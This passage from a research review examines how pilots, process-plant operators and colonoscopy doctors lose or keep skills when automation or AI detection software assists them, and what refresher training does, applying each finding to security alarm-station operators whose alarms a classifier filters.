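Casner and colleagues found no significant link between mind wandering and errors of control. But pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (*r* = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false (*r* = 0.76). Squaring these correlations shows that mind wandering is associated with about 31% and 58% of the variation between pilots. The study had only 16 pilots, so the correlations are imprecise, with approximate 95% confidence intervals of 0.09 to 0.83 for navigation errors and 0.42 to 0.91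 for stall warnings.

The researchers suggest that some pilots had stopped routinely following the flight while the computer navigated, and that their own skill declined as a result. If so, a pilot could maintain a skill by watching attentively, without performing the task by hand.

Distraction could also explain the navigation errors, since a distracted pilot may miss a turn without having lost any skill. It explains the stall warnings less well. The experimenters did not ask what pilots were thinking about during the instrument faults, so the correlation with fault handling is based on how much a pilot's mind wandered over the whole session. Still, a tired or less conscientious pilot might both daydream more and handle a fault worse, without one causing the other.

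### Lost, or never there?

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so nobody knows how well these 16 could navigate by beacon just after training. The navigation exercise measured the unaided test's *U*, but there was no *B* to subtract it from. The researchers also had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers without automation. Such pilots might have made some of the same errors at an unfamiliar airport with an unhelpful copilot.

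The instrument faults resemble a sudden takeover more than an unaided test, because the pilots didn't know the warning system was off. Some may have put less effort into diagnosing the faults because they expected the system to do it. Their results therefore reflect trust in the system as well as skill, as did those of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis in the life-support experiment.

Control may have lasted better than navigation simply because pilots still practiced it a little, rather than because it is a different type of skill. Eleven of the 16 pilots said that they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, though only two switched off the flight director as well. None practiced navigating by radio beacons in the same way. The evidence that control lasts better without any practice comes only from Mengelkoch's students and a handful of similar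 experiments.

### How much recent practice matters

If occasional practice preserves control, pilots who practice less should fly worse. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested this with 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline who had just passed their annual license check. They flew an approach by hand in a simulator, with one engine out, a crosswind and no flight director, and had to climb away when they could not see the runway. An examiner rated 22% of them tolerable but weak.

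Pilots had flown an average of three manual approaches in the past month. Those who had flown more of them held their airspeed more steadily (*r* = −0.44 between the number of approaches and the variation in speed). Total flying hours did not correlate significantly with any aspect of performance. Pilots with more hours in older, less automated aircraft used the controls somewhat more gently but did not fly more accurately.

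Ebbatson had 74 measures of performance, so chance alone would produce about four significant correlations with recent practice. He found twelve, and in all of them the pilots with more practice did better. The effect was clearest for airspeed, which was also the only thing Mengelkoch's better-trained students had become significantly worse at controlling. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) published the work as *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience*.

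*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets on an approach flown by hand from basic instruments. Haslbeck and Hoermann chose the 126 airline pilots at random, which avoided the risk that only confident pilots would volunteer. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or time since flight school.

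*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains, who had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. Seven of the captains (26%) and two of the first officers (7%) went outside the limits that a pilot must stay within to keep a license. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. The four groups in Haslbeck and Hoermann's study help separate the effect of practice from the effects of age and rank, but not from that of aircraft type.

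These results fit Casner's conclusion that control skills were "largely intact", because the researchers measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted large errors, such as a 10-knot deviation or a course needle at the end of its scale. Ebbatson measured how much speed varied, and Haslbeck and colleagues used a stricter limit for the needle. A pilot can fly more roughly than before without making an error that Casner would have counted.

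*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) is harder to reconcile with Casner's conclusion. Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five maneuvers on basic instruments without a briefing. On a five-point scale where 4 met the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, the average was below 4 for every maneuver. Takeoffs scored highest, at 3.2. Holding, in which the pilot flies a fixed pattern while waiting for clearance, scored lowest, at under 2.4. Pilots almost never fly a hold on basic instruments, but holding also requires them to keep track of their position, so the low score could reflect either lack of practice or the type of skill.

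Gillen found no significant difference between pilots of wide-body aircraft, who make few landings, and pilots of narrow-body aircraft, who make many. This conflicts with Haslbeck and Hoermann's finding, but Gillen had only 12 wide-body pilots and could easily have missed a moderate difference. All 30 of his pilots had agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they could fly most of these maneuvers on basic instruments. An alarm station would be unwise to rely on its operators' own opinions of their skills.

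### From the cockpit to the alarm station

The table matches parts of alarm assessment with the closest thing that Casner and colleagues tested. The matches are judgments, and some are closer than others.

| Part of the operator's job | Closest pilot skill | How the 16 pilots did |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a camera | Flying by hand | Few large errors |
| Calling up playback, picking a cause from a menu | Tuning a radio beacon | 15 of 16 succeeded |
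| Noticing that something does not fit | Noticing a faulty instrument | 47 of 48 faults |
| Checking another camera or sensor | Checking other instruments | 36 of 48 faults |
| Working out the cause | Diagnosing the fault | 37 of 48 faults |
| Following alarms as they develop across the site | Keeping track of the route | 1 of 16 made no errors |

If operators resemble these pilots, those who work for a few years with a classifier filtering their alarms will still handle the console fluently, and they may still say when an alarm looks odd. But they will more often name a cause without checking the wind or the neighboring sensor, and they will lose track of how the alarms relate to each other. A supervisor who watches an operator turn the camera and clear the alarm in seconds could easily mistake that fluency for good assessment.

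The match is weakest for the menus, because working through a menu is a procedure, and Mengelkoch's students forgot procedures. Operators may still retain this skill, since the console displays the choices and they don't have to remember them. Their skill at tasks they must do from memory, such as switching to a backup system they almost never use, may fade much faster.

The figure for noticing faults is probably too optimistic for security operators. Pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, and a bad altimeter matters to them immediately, while an operator on a quiet night expects an alarm to be caused by a deer. Pilots also read needles and numbers, whereas operators often have to judge a blurred shape on video. None of these experiments tested anything like telling a crawling person from an animal, so they don't show whether that ability lasts.

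Pilots may also get more out of their remaining practice than operators do. A pilot who flies an approach badly sees the aircraft drift off the path within seconds. Operators often get no such feedback, so an hour of assessing alarms probably does less to maintain skill than an hour of hand flying. Casner and colleagues also caution that skill at controlling an aircraft lasts well only in people who first mastered it. An operator hired after the filter was introduced may never have mastered any part of alarm assessment.

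The biggest difference between pilots and security operators is what the automation leaves them to watch. A pilot can follow the flight computer from one point to the next and check its work against the chart, and Casner's results suggest that pilots who do this may keep more of their skill. Operators could do much the same with a sorting display but not with an upstream filter, so with a filter they could lose more skill than the pilots did.

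## What happens to process operators' skills between emergencies, and what refreshes them?

Operators of chemical plants and power stations spend most of their time watching automatic controls that work. Occasionally they have to restart a plant or find out why a reading has gone wrong, and a mistake can start a fire. After Hurricane Harvey in August 2017, the US Chemical Safety Board warned companies to take special care when restarting, because a lot happens at once and operators run many normally automatic systems by hand. *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019) cites the warning as a reason to study how well people remember such tasks.

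Fault finding is the closer match to alarm assessment. An operator notices something odd, checks other readings and settles on a cause. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) describes a refinery where the control system showed signs of a leaking valve during preparations for maintenance. Nobody recognized the leak, flammable liquid collected, and an operator was burned in the fire. This doesn't show that anyone had lost a skill, but the operators, like someone watching a perimeter, had to work out what a few ambiguous signals meant.

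Experiments on simulated plants also fill a gap in the pilot research. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, so they had no earlier score for comparison. With a simulated plant, researchers can train people to a known level, keep them away from the plant, and test them again.

### Eight months away

Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, trained 25 students and staff at a British university for about six hours on a simulated spacecraft life-support system, much like the one in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. Automatic controllers kept the oxygen, pressure and temperature in range, and participants had to diagnose faults and take over when something failed. Eight months later, 17 of the participants returned without having practiced since. After a three-minute warm-up, they ran the system for an hour.

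They had forgotten surprisingly little. They got 18.2% of diagnoses wrong at the first attempt, compared with 13.1% before the break, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also kept the system in range better than before.

The clearest loss was in speed, and it depended on how people had been trained. Half of the original group had learned to follow a written guide to each fault, and the rest had learned how the parts of the system affect one another. Sauer and colleagues took these two types of training from a 1985 review by Morris and Rouse. After the break, people who had learned to follow the guide took 131 seconds to identify a fault, up from 92. The others took 113 seconds, up from 109. An alarm station operator who understands why gusts set off a certain sensor might also keep the skill longer than one who has memorized a checklist.

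However, the experiment was small. Sauer and colleagues put their chance of detecting a real effect at 12% to 52%, depending on the comparison, so accuracy may have fallen undetected. Participants also had the fault guide in front of them in both sessions. The overall improvement in control came from the hardest faults, which the researchers had asked about in detail after the first session. On the faults practiced in training, the time out of range roughly doubled, though only from 0.4% to 0.9%.

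### When one skill falls and another rises

Other people did much worse on the same simulation after a much shorter break. In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues gave 40 technical students just over three hours of training, then tested them immediately, after two weeks and after six weeks. One group practised the same faults repeatedly. Another alternated between focusing on diagnosis and on control. The third did the same, but the instructor also froze the simulation and asked what was happening and what to do next.

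| Students who drilled, on practiced faults | Right after training | After 2 weeks | After 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 21.5% | 51.3% | 33.3% |
| Time with the system out of range | 11.6% | 3.5% | 8.6% |

Diagnosis was worst after two weeks, when control was best, and the other groups showed broadly the same pattern. Burkolter and colleagues speculate that students concentrated on control while the training was fresh, and later turned to diagnosis because they could look up the faults in the manual. Diagnosis recovered after six weeks, but the test at two weeks had given students more practice and the faults differed between sessions, so the recovery doesn't mean that memory improved by itself.

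Something similar could happen at an alarm station. If operators under pressure concentrate on clearing alarms quickly, a supervisor who measures only speed will see an improvement while the operators' accuracy falls.

Drilling helped mainly with the faults that students had drilled. Students who had answered questions about the situation did relatively better on new faults, though the evidence was weak for accuracy and somewhat stronger for speed. General rules may help too. In *The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*, Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues tested 39 trainee operators from Swiss chemical companies, who are closer to working professionals than university students are. About half spent 25 minutes of a four-hour course learning six rules of thumb for diagnosing faults and keeping the system stable. A week later, the trainees who had learned the rules diagnosed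 faults better than the others, but they were more tired and did worse on their secondary tasks.

### Half an hour in week two

*Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018), from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, makes the most direct comparison of refreshers. Each of its three studies had 80 engineering students operate a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. To start the plant, a student has to complete 13 steps within a few minutes, opening valves, waiting for tanks to fill and switching on heaters.

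The studies differed in what the student had to do besides the 13 steps. In the fixed task, there was nothing else to do. In the branching task, the student then had to read two temperatures and choose between two further sets of steps. In the parallel task, the student had to watch another tank throughout the start-up and adjust the plant when the tank's level got too high or too low.

Everyone trained for two hours in week 1. In week 2, three-quarters of the students came back for a refresher of about 30 minutes:

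- **Practice:** they started the plant four times and could consult the manual.
- **Skill test:** they had one chance to start it without the manual, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them.
- **Symbolic rehearsal:** they never touched the plant. They put the steps in order, filled in missing words, looked for errors in a written procedure and then marked their own answers.

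The remaining students had no refresher. In week 3, everyone started the plant without help, and Frank and Kluge scored the first attempt. The table gives the average number of mistakes, calculated from the percentages they report.

| Refresher in week 2 | Fixed task (of 15 possible) | Branching task (of 19) | Parallel task (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 3.9 (26%) | 6.7 (35%) | 7.4 (35%) |
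| Skill test | 5.9 (39%) | 11.4 (60%) | 10.1 (48%) |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 6.3 (42%) | 11.4 (60%) | 9.0 (43%) |
| None | 8.0 (53%) | 12.7 (67%) | 13.4 (64%) |

Students without a refresher produced far less purified gas after two weeks. On their best training runs they had averaged 337 liters in the fixed task, 396 in the branching task and 490 in the parallel task. On their first attempt in week 3 they averaged 83, 19 and 44. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the forgetting, because it sets the best of four attempts against a single one and because an early mistake can leave a student with no gas at all.

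The mistakes give a better idea of how much each refresher helped. Averaged over the three studies, every group had made about 20% of the possible mistakes at the end of training. For each refresher, the share of the later increase that it prevented is

share prevented = 1 − (*R* / *N*)

where *R* is the rise in mistakes with the refresher and *N* is the rise without one. Mistakes rose by about 41 percentage points without a refresher and by 13 with practice, so practice prevented roughly two-thirds of the increase. The skill test and symbolic rehearsal each prevented about a third. These are rough figures, since they are based on group averages and each group in each study had 20 students or fewer.

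Refreshers had a statistically significant overall benefit, and practice was significantly better than the skill test when Frank and Kluge combined the three studies. Of the individual studies, only the branching study showed a significant difference in mistakes between practice and testing. Its task is also the closest of the three to alarm assessment, because students have to read the situation before deciding what to do. In that study, students who had taken the skill test or done the symbolic rehearsal made almost as many mistakes as students who had no refresher.

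### Why didn't testing win?

Many psychologists would have expected the skill test to do best. In experiments with facts and texts, people who test themselves on something often remember it longer than people who study it again. Psychologists call this the testing effect and usually explain it by the effort of recalling the answer.

Frank and Kluge found that practice preserved skill better than a skill test did, but the comparison was uneven. The practice group started the plant four times with the correct steps at hand, while the skill-test group started it once without them. A student who had forgotten step 5 could look it up during practice but could only guess in the skill test. Because the groups differed in both the number of attempts and the guidance they had, the result doesn't show that recalling a skill from memory is a poor way to keep it.

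The type of task may also matter. Colleagues suggested to Frank and Kluge that the testing effect is more likely with static material than with a plant that keeps changing, and researchers disagree about how well the effect holds for complex material. A recorded alarm with a known cause is arguably closer to static material than to a running plant. If so, testing could work better for alarm assessment than it did in Bochum, particularly if operators learn the right answer afterwards.

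Frank and Kluge nevertheless suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time. Their own procedure gives little support for this. The skill test and the practice session each took about half an hour, and Frank and Kluge supervised the test one student at a time, while students practiced in groups of four. Practice might well be cheaper for a security manager who has to find someone to cover the console.

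Exercises away from the controls do less to maintain skill. Klostermann and colleagues reviewed 58 publications from 1972 to 2019 and concluded that refreshers without hands-on work preserved people's knowledge of a procedure, but their skill at carrying it out still declined moderately. Frank and Kluge had earlier found that carrying out a procedure was a more effective refresher than answering questions about it. An operator could therefore pass a written test on the causes of nuisance alarms and still be slow or wrong at the console.

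### Is the skill gone or only hard to reach?

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork's new theory of disuse (1992) offers one explanation of what happens during a break. According to the theory, what people have learned stays in long-term memory but becomes harder to retrieve. Retrieval strength is how easily a memory comes to mind at a given moment. Using the memory raises it, while learning or using related things lowers it. Someone who changes a password may be unable to recall the old one after a month, yet recognize it immediately.

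This would make a classifier's effects uneven. If nearly all the alarms that get past the filter come from animals, the operator will think of "animal" more and more easily and "failing sensor" less and less easily, despite once knowing both well. How easily the operator recalls a failing sensor would depend on both how long ago they last saw one and what they have seen since.

The theory also predicts that people relearn a skill quickly, since they only have to recover access to it. Some evidence comes from Kluge and colleagues, who trained 76 engineering students on the fixed start-up task, gave about half of them the practice refresher a week later, and tested everyone in week 3 with five attempts in a row. On the first attempt, the two groups with a refresher averaged 257 and 276 liters, and the two without one averaged 127 and 150. By the third attempt, the groups no longer differed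 significantly.

The students who got no refresher caught up without seeing the manual again. This fits the idea that the procedure was still in memory, but it isn't a strong test of the theory. The plant's tanks and temperatures respond to every action, so the students could have worked out some of the steps again from those responses. A better test would have compared these students with newcomers who had the same number of attempts.

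Quick relearning would reduce training costs, because a short session could restore a skill that took much longer to learn. It would help less during an actual intrusion. In Bochum, a student who made two poor attempts lost at most six minutes of simulated production, but a security operator may have only one chance to recognize the intruder. The students could also see from the amount of gas whether an attempt had worked, and security operators seldom get such feedback.

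Kluge and colleagues also tested the effect of stress by having half of the students give a mock job interview and do mental arithmetic in front of two unfriendly evaluators in white coats before the test in week 3. Their levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose, but they produced about as much gas as the others. They were worse at remembering to report a tank level every 50 seconds, missing on average about half a reading more out of three. The refresher improved performance on this task too, but it did not make students less sensitive to stress. A stressed alarm station operator might similarly judge the alarm on the screen correctly but forget to check the next zone.

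### Does any of this apply to alarm stations?

The Bochum students were beginners with two hours of training, and experienced operators would probably lose less skill in two weeks. Klostermann and colleagues found that experience reduces skill decay but doesn't prevent it. The best refresher may also depend on experience. The researchers recommend hands-on practice for beginners, and suggest exercises that make experienced operators think about how the parts of a system interact. The Bochum results may therefore be most relevant to operators who started after the filter was introduced and have never assessed many alarms.

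A bigger problem is that Frank and Kluge tested students one week after the refresher, and they caution against applying their results to breaks of months or years. A site that wants to hold refreshers every three months can't tell from their experiments whether the benefit of half an hour of practice would last that long. The eight-month experiment suggests that some diagnostic skill lasts much longer than skill at the start-up procedure did, but its participants had trained for three times as long and could use a guide.

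It's also unclear whether people forget how to assess alarms quickly. In Klostermann and colleagues' review, people tended to forget tasks with many separate steps in a set order, such as starting a power plant. They better retained continuous tasks, which in the review include solving problems and making judgments. On that basis, an operator should forget how to tell wind from an intruder more slowly than the students forgot their 13 steps. But an alarm has a clear beginning and end, like the tasks people forget quickly, and the pilots in Casner's study had more trouble working out what to do than doing it. The categories are too broad to settle the question, and the review notes that researchers use "complex task" for very different things, from following a procedure to doing two jobs at once.

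The finding most likely to carry over to alarm stations is that some refresher is better than none. It held on average across the three Bochum studies, and Klostermann and colleagues reached the same conclusion from a much more varied set of experiments, some of them in the field. The advantage of hands-on practice could plausibly carry over too, provided operators find out the right answers. How large the benefit would be is unknown.

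Refreshing each operator's skill separately might not be enough. American nuclear plants must staff two alarm stations, and their operators have to share information during an attack. According to Klostermann and colleagues, teams lose some skill over time at coordinating and sharing information, beyond what their members lose individually. The reviewers found no study of a refresher for whole teams doing complex tasks.

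## Do people get worse at reading images after AI has helped them?

Colonoscopy is closer to video assessment than the work of pilots or process operators is. Doctors guide a camera through the large bowel and watch a screen for growths, which can be small, flat and almost the same color as the surrounding tissue. Many now use software that analyzes the same video and marks possible growths. Clinics can switch the software off, so researchers can check how well doctors do without it.

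In a colonoscopy, doctors most want to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop cancer later, so the rate reflects skill, but it also depends on how many of the patients have adenomas.

### Four Polish clinics

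*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced detection software in late 2021. The centers were taking part in a trial, so the software automatically switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each center after the software arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it.

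The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before the AI software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, the rate fell to 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

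Detection of the most dangerous growths did not fall. The doctors found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy in both periods, and six cancers before and eight after, though these numbers are too small to rule out a change.

The drop also varied a great deal between centers. The "after" figures in this table follow from the totals in the paper.

| Center | Before AI | After AI, on days without it | Change in points |
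|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell most at the two centers where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, because an unusually good three months is partly luck and the next three will probably be more ordinary. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not a significant change. About two-thirds of the overall drop therefore came from five people, and something particular to them or their clinics could have caused much of it.

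### Did the patients change?

No comparable clinics went without the software, so the researchers could not tell whether detection would have fallen anyway. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a much larger American study that had such a comparison, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals. Detection rose by four points where the software was available and fell slightly where it was not. That fall was much smaller than six points, but it shows that detection can fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

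Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the "after" period, may also have affected the results. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were busier and more tired.

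The workload objection may be weaker than it looks. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and Budzyń and colleagues explain that the suspension let the centers take more of these patients from their waiting lists. Some of the extra work presumably replaced screening the same doctors would otherwise have done. But the waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas than earlier patients, which strengthens a different objection. Adjusting for age and sex would correct only part of such a difference, and the researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had the colonoscopy.

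Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, also thinks in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that differences between the patients probably remain after the adjustment, and points out that the paper gives little detail on how patients entered the study. The paper also doesn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which might have shown whether they were rushing. Before AI, the four centers contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies, which looks more like a quota of about 200 each than all the colonoscopies they did in three months. If there was a quota, the jump in workload may be partly an artifact too.

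Budzyń and colleagues answer that the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, both of which would normally raise detection. But these patients were also slightly younger (median age 59 rather than 62), and younger people have fewer adenomas.

The colonoscopies done with AI may be the best clue to whether AI caused the decline. In the "after" period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, though the difference was not significant after adjustment for other factors. In 20 randomized trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, such software raised detection by an average of eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that working with AI makes doctors worse without it, and that the trials therefore exaggerate its benefit by comparing it with unaided doctors whose skills it has already reduced.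 But if the later patients had fewer adenomas, detection would fall both with and without the software, as it did here, and the true effect of AI on the doctors could be much smaller than six points, or zero.

### Less skill or less searching?

Even if the drop was real, skill decay is a poor explanation for it. Osmani doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may instead have changed their habits. The doctors had also hardly stopped practicing, since they still performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, about four-fifths as many as before.

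Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the software and grew less motivated, focused and responsible when it was off. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less around the screen when they had the software's help. They also cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they expected help from software. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, in a letter to the journal, interpret the reduced eye movement as a sign that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. They add that the doctors in Troya's experiment also mistook normal tissue for growths more often. At an alarm station, the equivalent would be operators mistaking more false alarms for real threats, as well as missing more real ones.

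Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a less worrying explanation, "skill reallocation", in another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, which has the same title as the original paper. When software reliably spots growths, doctors may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this shift is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. They recommend regular periods with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. But nobody measured where the Polish doctors directed their effort, so the original study can't show that they shifted it to other useful tasks.

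People can also do worse without AI so soon after using it that forgetting can't be the cause. In *Borrowed or kept?*, an experiment on a writing task, people told to adopt an AI's output reasoned worse on their own 20 minutes later than people who had never used it. Those who had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI did no worse than people who had never used it. Writing is very different from watching video, but the result suggests that the effect depends partly on whether people make their own judgment before they see the software's answer.

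The Polish study has the baseline *B* described earlier in the tests for alarm stations, which Casner's study of pilots lacked. Its later score is harder to match to one of those tests. The doctors could tell whether the software was on, so they did not have to take over suddenly, but they were doing ordinary work rather than a test on which they might have tried harder. The six-point drop could therefore include both lost skill and lost attention.

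In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as a way of generating hypotheses and say the field now needs trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### Two studies that found no loss

Yuichi Mori also worked on a Norwegian study that followed the same doctors before they had AI software, while they used it and after it was removed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors at three clinics. Each doctor aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies in each period. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimeters, whether or not it was an adenoma.

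The six experienced doctors found such growths in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after it was removed, which was not a significant change. Three of them improved and three got worse. The odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower end corresponds to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the study doesn't rule out a loss of up to about five points.

The experienced doctors did no better while the software was on, either. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the tool and made little use of it. Doctors who ignore an aid have little reason to get worse when it is removed, so their results may be weak evidence about people who depend on one, such as alarm station operators, who can't ignore an upstream filter.

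Pedersen and colleagues think their results differ from the Polish ones because the Polish doctors were tested while they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians were tested after they had stopped. A habit of waiting for the software's marks might fade once the marks are gone. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a filter that breaks down for a night, and the Norwegian result to a site that has gone back to manual assessment.

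A Japanese study casts some doubt on that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one center from January 2021 to December 2023. Half the examination rooms had the software, and the doctors worked both with and without it throughout, much as in Poland. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from rooms with AI to 2,356 similar patients from rooms without it. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 doctors.

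The researchers tracked detection with cumulative summation, which keeps a running total of how far results fall above or below an expected rate. A lasting change appears as a bend in the plotted line. In rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, and the others showed no significant change.

Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and that could hide a loss. A gradual trend over three years may also reveal little about a drop in the first few weeks. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the results reassuring but notes that developers of the software were among the researchers. (The editorial also describes the Polish drop as greatest among less experienced doctors, although all 19 were experienced.)

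Another dispute about the Japanese study concerns what the software led doctors to notice. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggested that the software distracts doctors from dangerous growths with trivial ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues gave the numbers as 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. They argued that the cancers, which averaged 20.6 millimeters across, were too large for the software to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. That is plausible, but the same differences could also have made detection without AI look better than it was.

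| Study | Doctors | Detection without AI, before | Detection without AI, later | Time of the later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While using AI on other days |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After removal of the AI |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After removal of the AI |
| Okumura and colleagues | 53, no novices | Not comparable | No decline over three years | While using AI in other rooms |

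The Polish figures count adenomas and the Norwegian ones count growths of at least 5 millimeters, so only the changes within each row are meaningful. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or a design open to confounding. The nine studies Sánchez appraised in detail do not include the Norwegian or Japanese ones, which further weaken the case for a lasting loss. An experienced doctor may get worse soon after AI arrives, but the evidence doesn't show that this usually happens or that it lasts.

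### People who learn with the software on

Trainees may never build the skill in the first place. Those who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI may never learn to tell when it is wrong, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans. The review found no direct evidence of skill loss in sonographers. Levartovsky and Kopylov share this worry about trainees in colonoscopy and want them to have regular sessions with the software off.

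The best direct test so far suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of six doctors, three trained with detection software and three without. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In each doctor's first 1,000 colonoscopies without AI after training, those who had learned with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss (12.5% compared with 7.1%).

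The 6,000 colonoscopies make the difference look more certain than it is. The researchers' 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points treats the colonoscopies as the sample, but the comparison is between two groups of three doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. With that much variation, one talented or careless doctor could produce a gap of five points. Still, the result gives no sign that training with AI left these doctors unable to work without it.

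The trainees may have learned from the software because it marked possible growths they might have missed, and the supervisor could explain whether each one was a growth. The AI-trained doctors also took about nine minutes to withdraw the camera, compared with eight for the others, though 38% of these times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts got the AI-trained doctors into the habit of looking carefully.

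The less experienced doctors in Norway, who had performed between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, did not clearly keep what they gained. They found growths in 31.9% of patients before they had the software, 39.5% with it on and 36.3% after its removal. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a growth after removal were almost the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The unadjusted 36.3% may overstate how much they kept, because three of the seven doctors, all of whom had started with below-average detection, performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in that last phase.

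Together, these results suggest that beginners can learn to read images while software helps them, at least when they see every image and have a supervisor. The results don't show what happens to beginners who see only the images the software passes on, as new security operators would if a classifier filtered their alarms first.

### The images an operator never sees

The software in all these colonoscopy studies added marks to a picture that the doctor was already watching. The doctor guided the camera, inspected the bowel and decided what to remove, whether the software was on or off. But when a classifier filters out alarms before they reach a security operator, the operator doesn't see those events at all.

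The colonoscopy findings therefore apply more to sorting displays than to filters. An operator who sees a label on every alarm could stop searching the video and wait for the label, as the Polish doctors may have waited for marks. A filter would also take away most of the operator's practice, whereas those doctors kept most of theirs. If lapses in attention and loss of skill are separate causes of the out-of-the-loop problem, a filter could lead to both.

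The doctors had other advantages over alarm station operators. They found an adenoma in about one in four patients, whereas most operators will never see a real intruder. A laboratory also examined the tissue the doctors removed, which gave them some feedback, though not about growths they had missed.

Breast screening is a little closer to filtering, since AI can reduce how many images each radiologist reads. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which standard screening used two radiologists for each mammogram. AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, though at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The trial's analyses cover detection, workload and cancers that appeared between screenings, so they don't show whether radiologists who read fewer mammograms got worse at reading them without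 AI.

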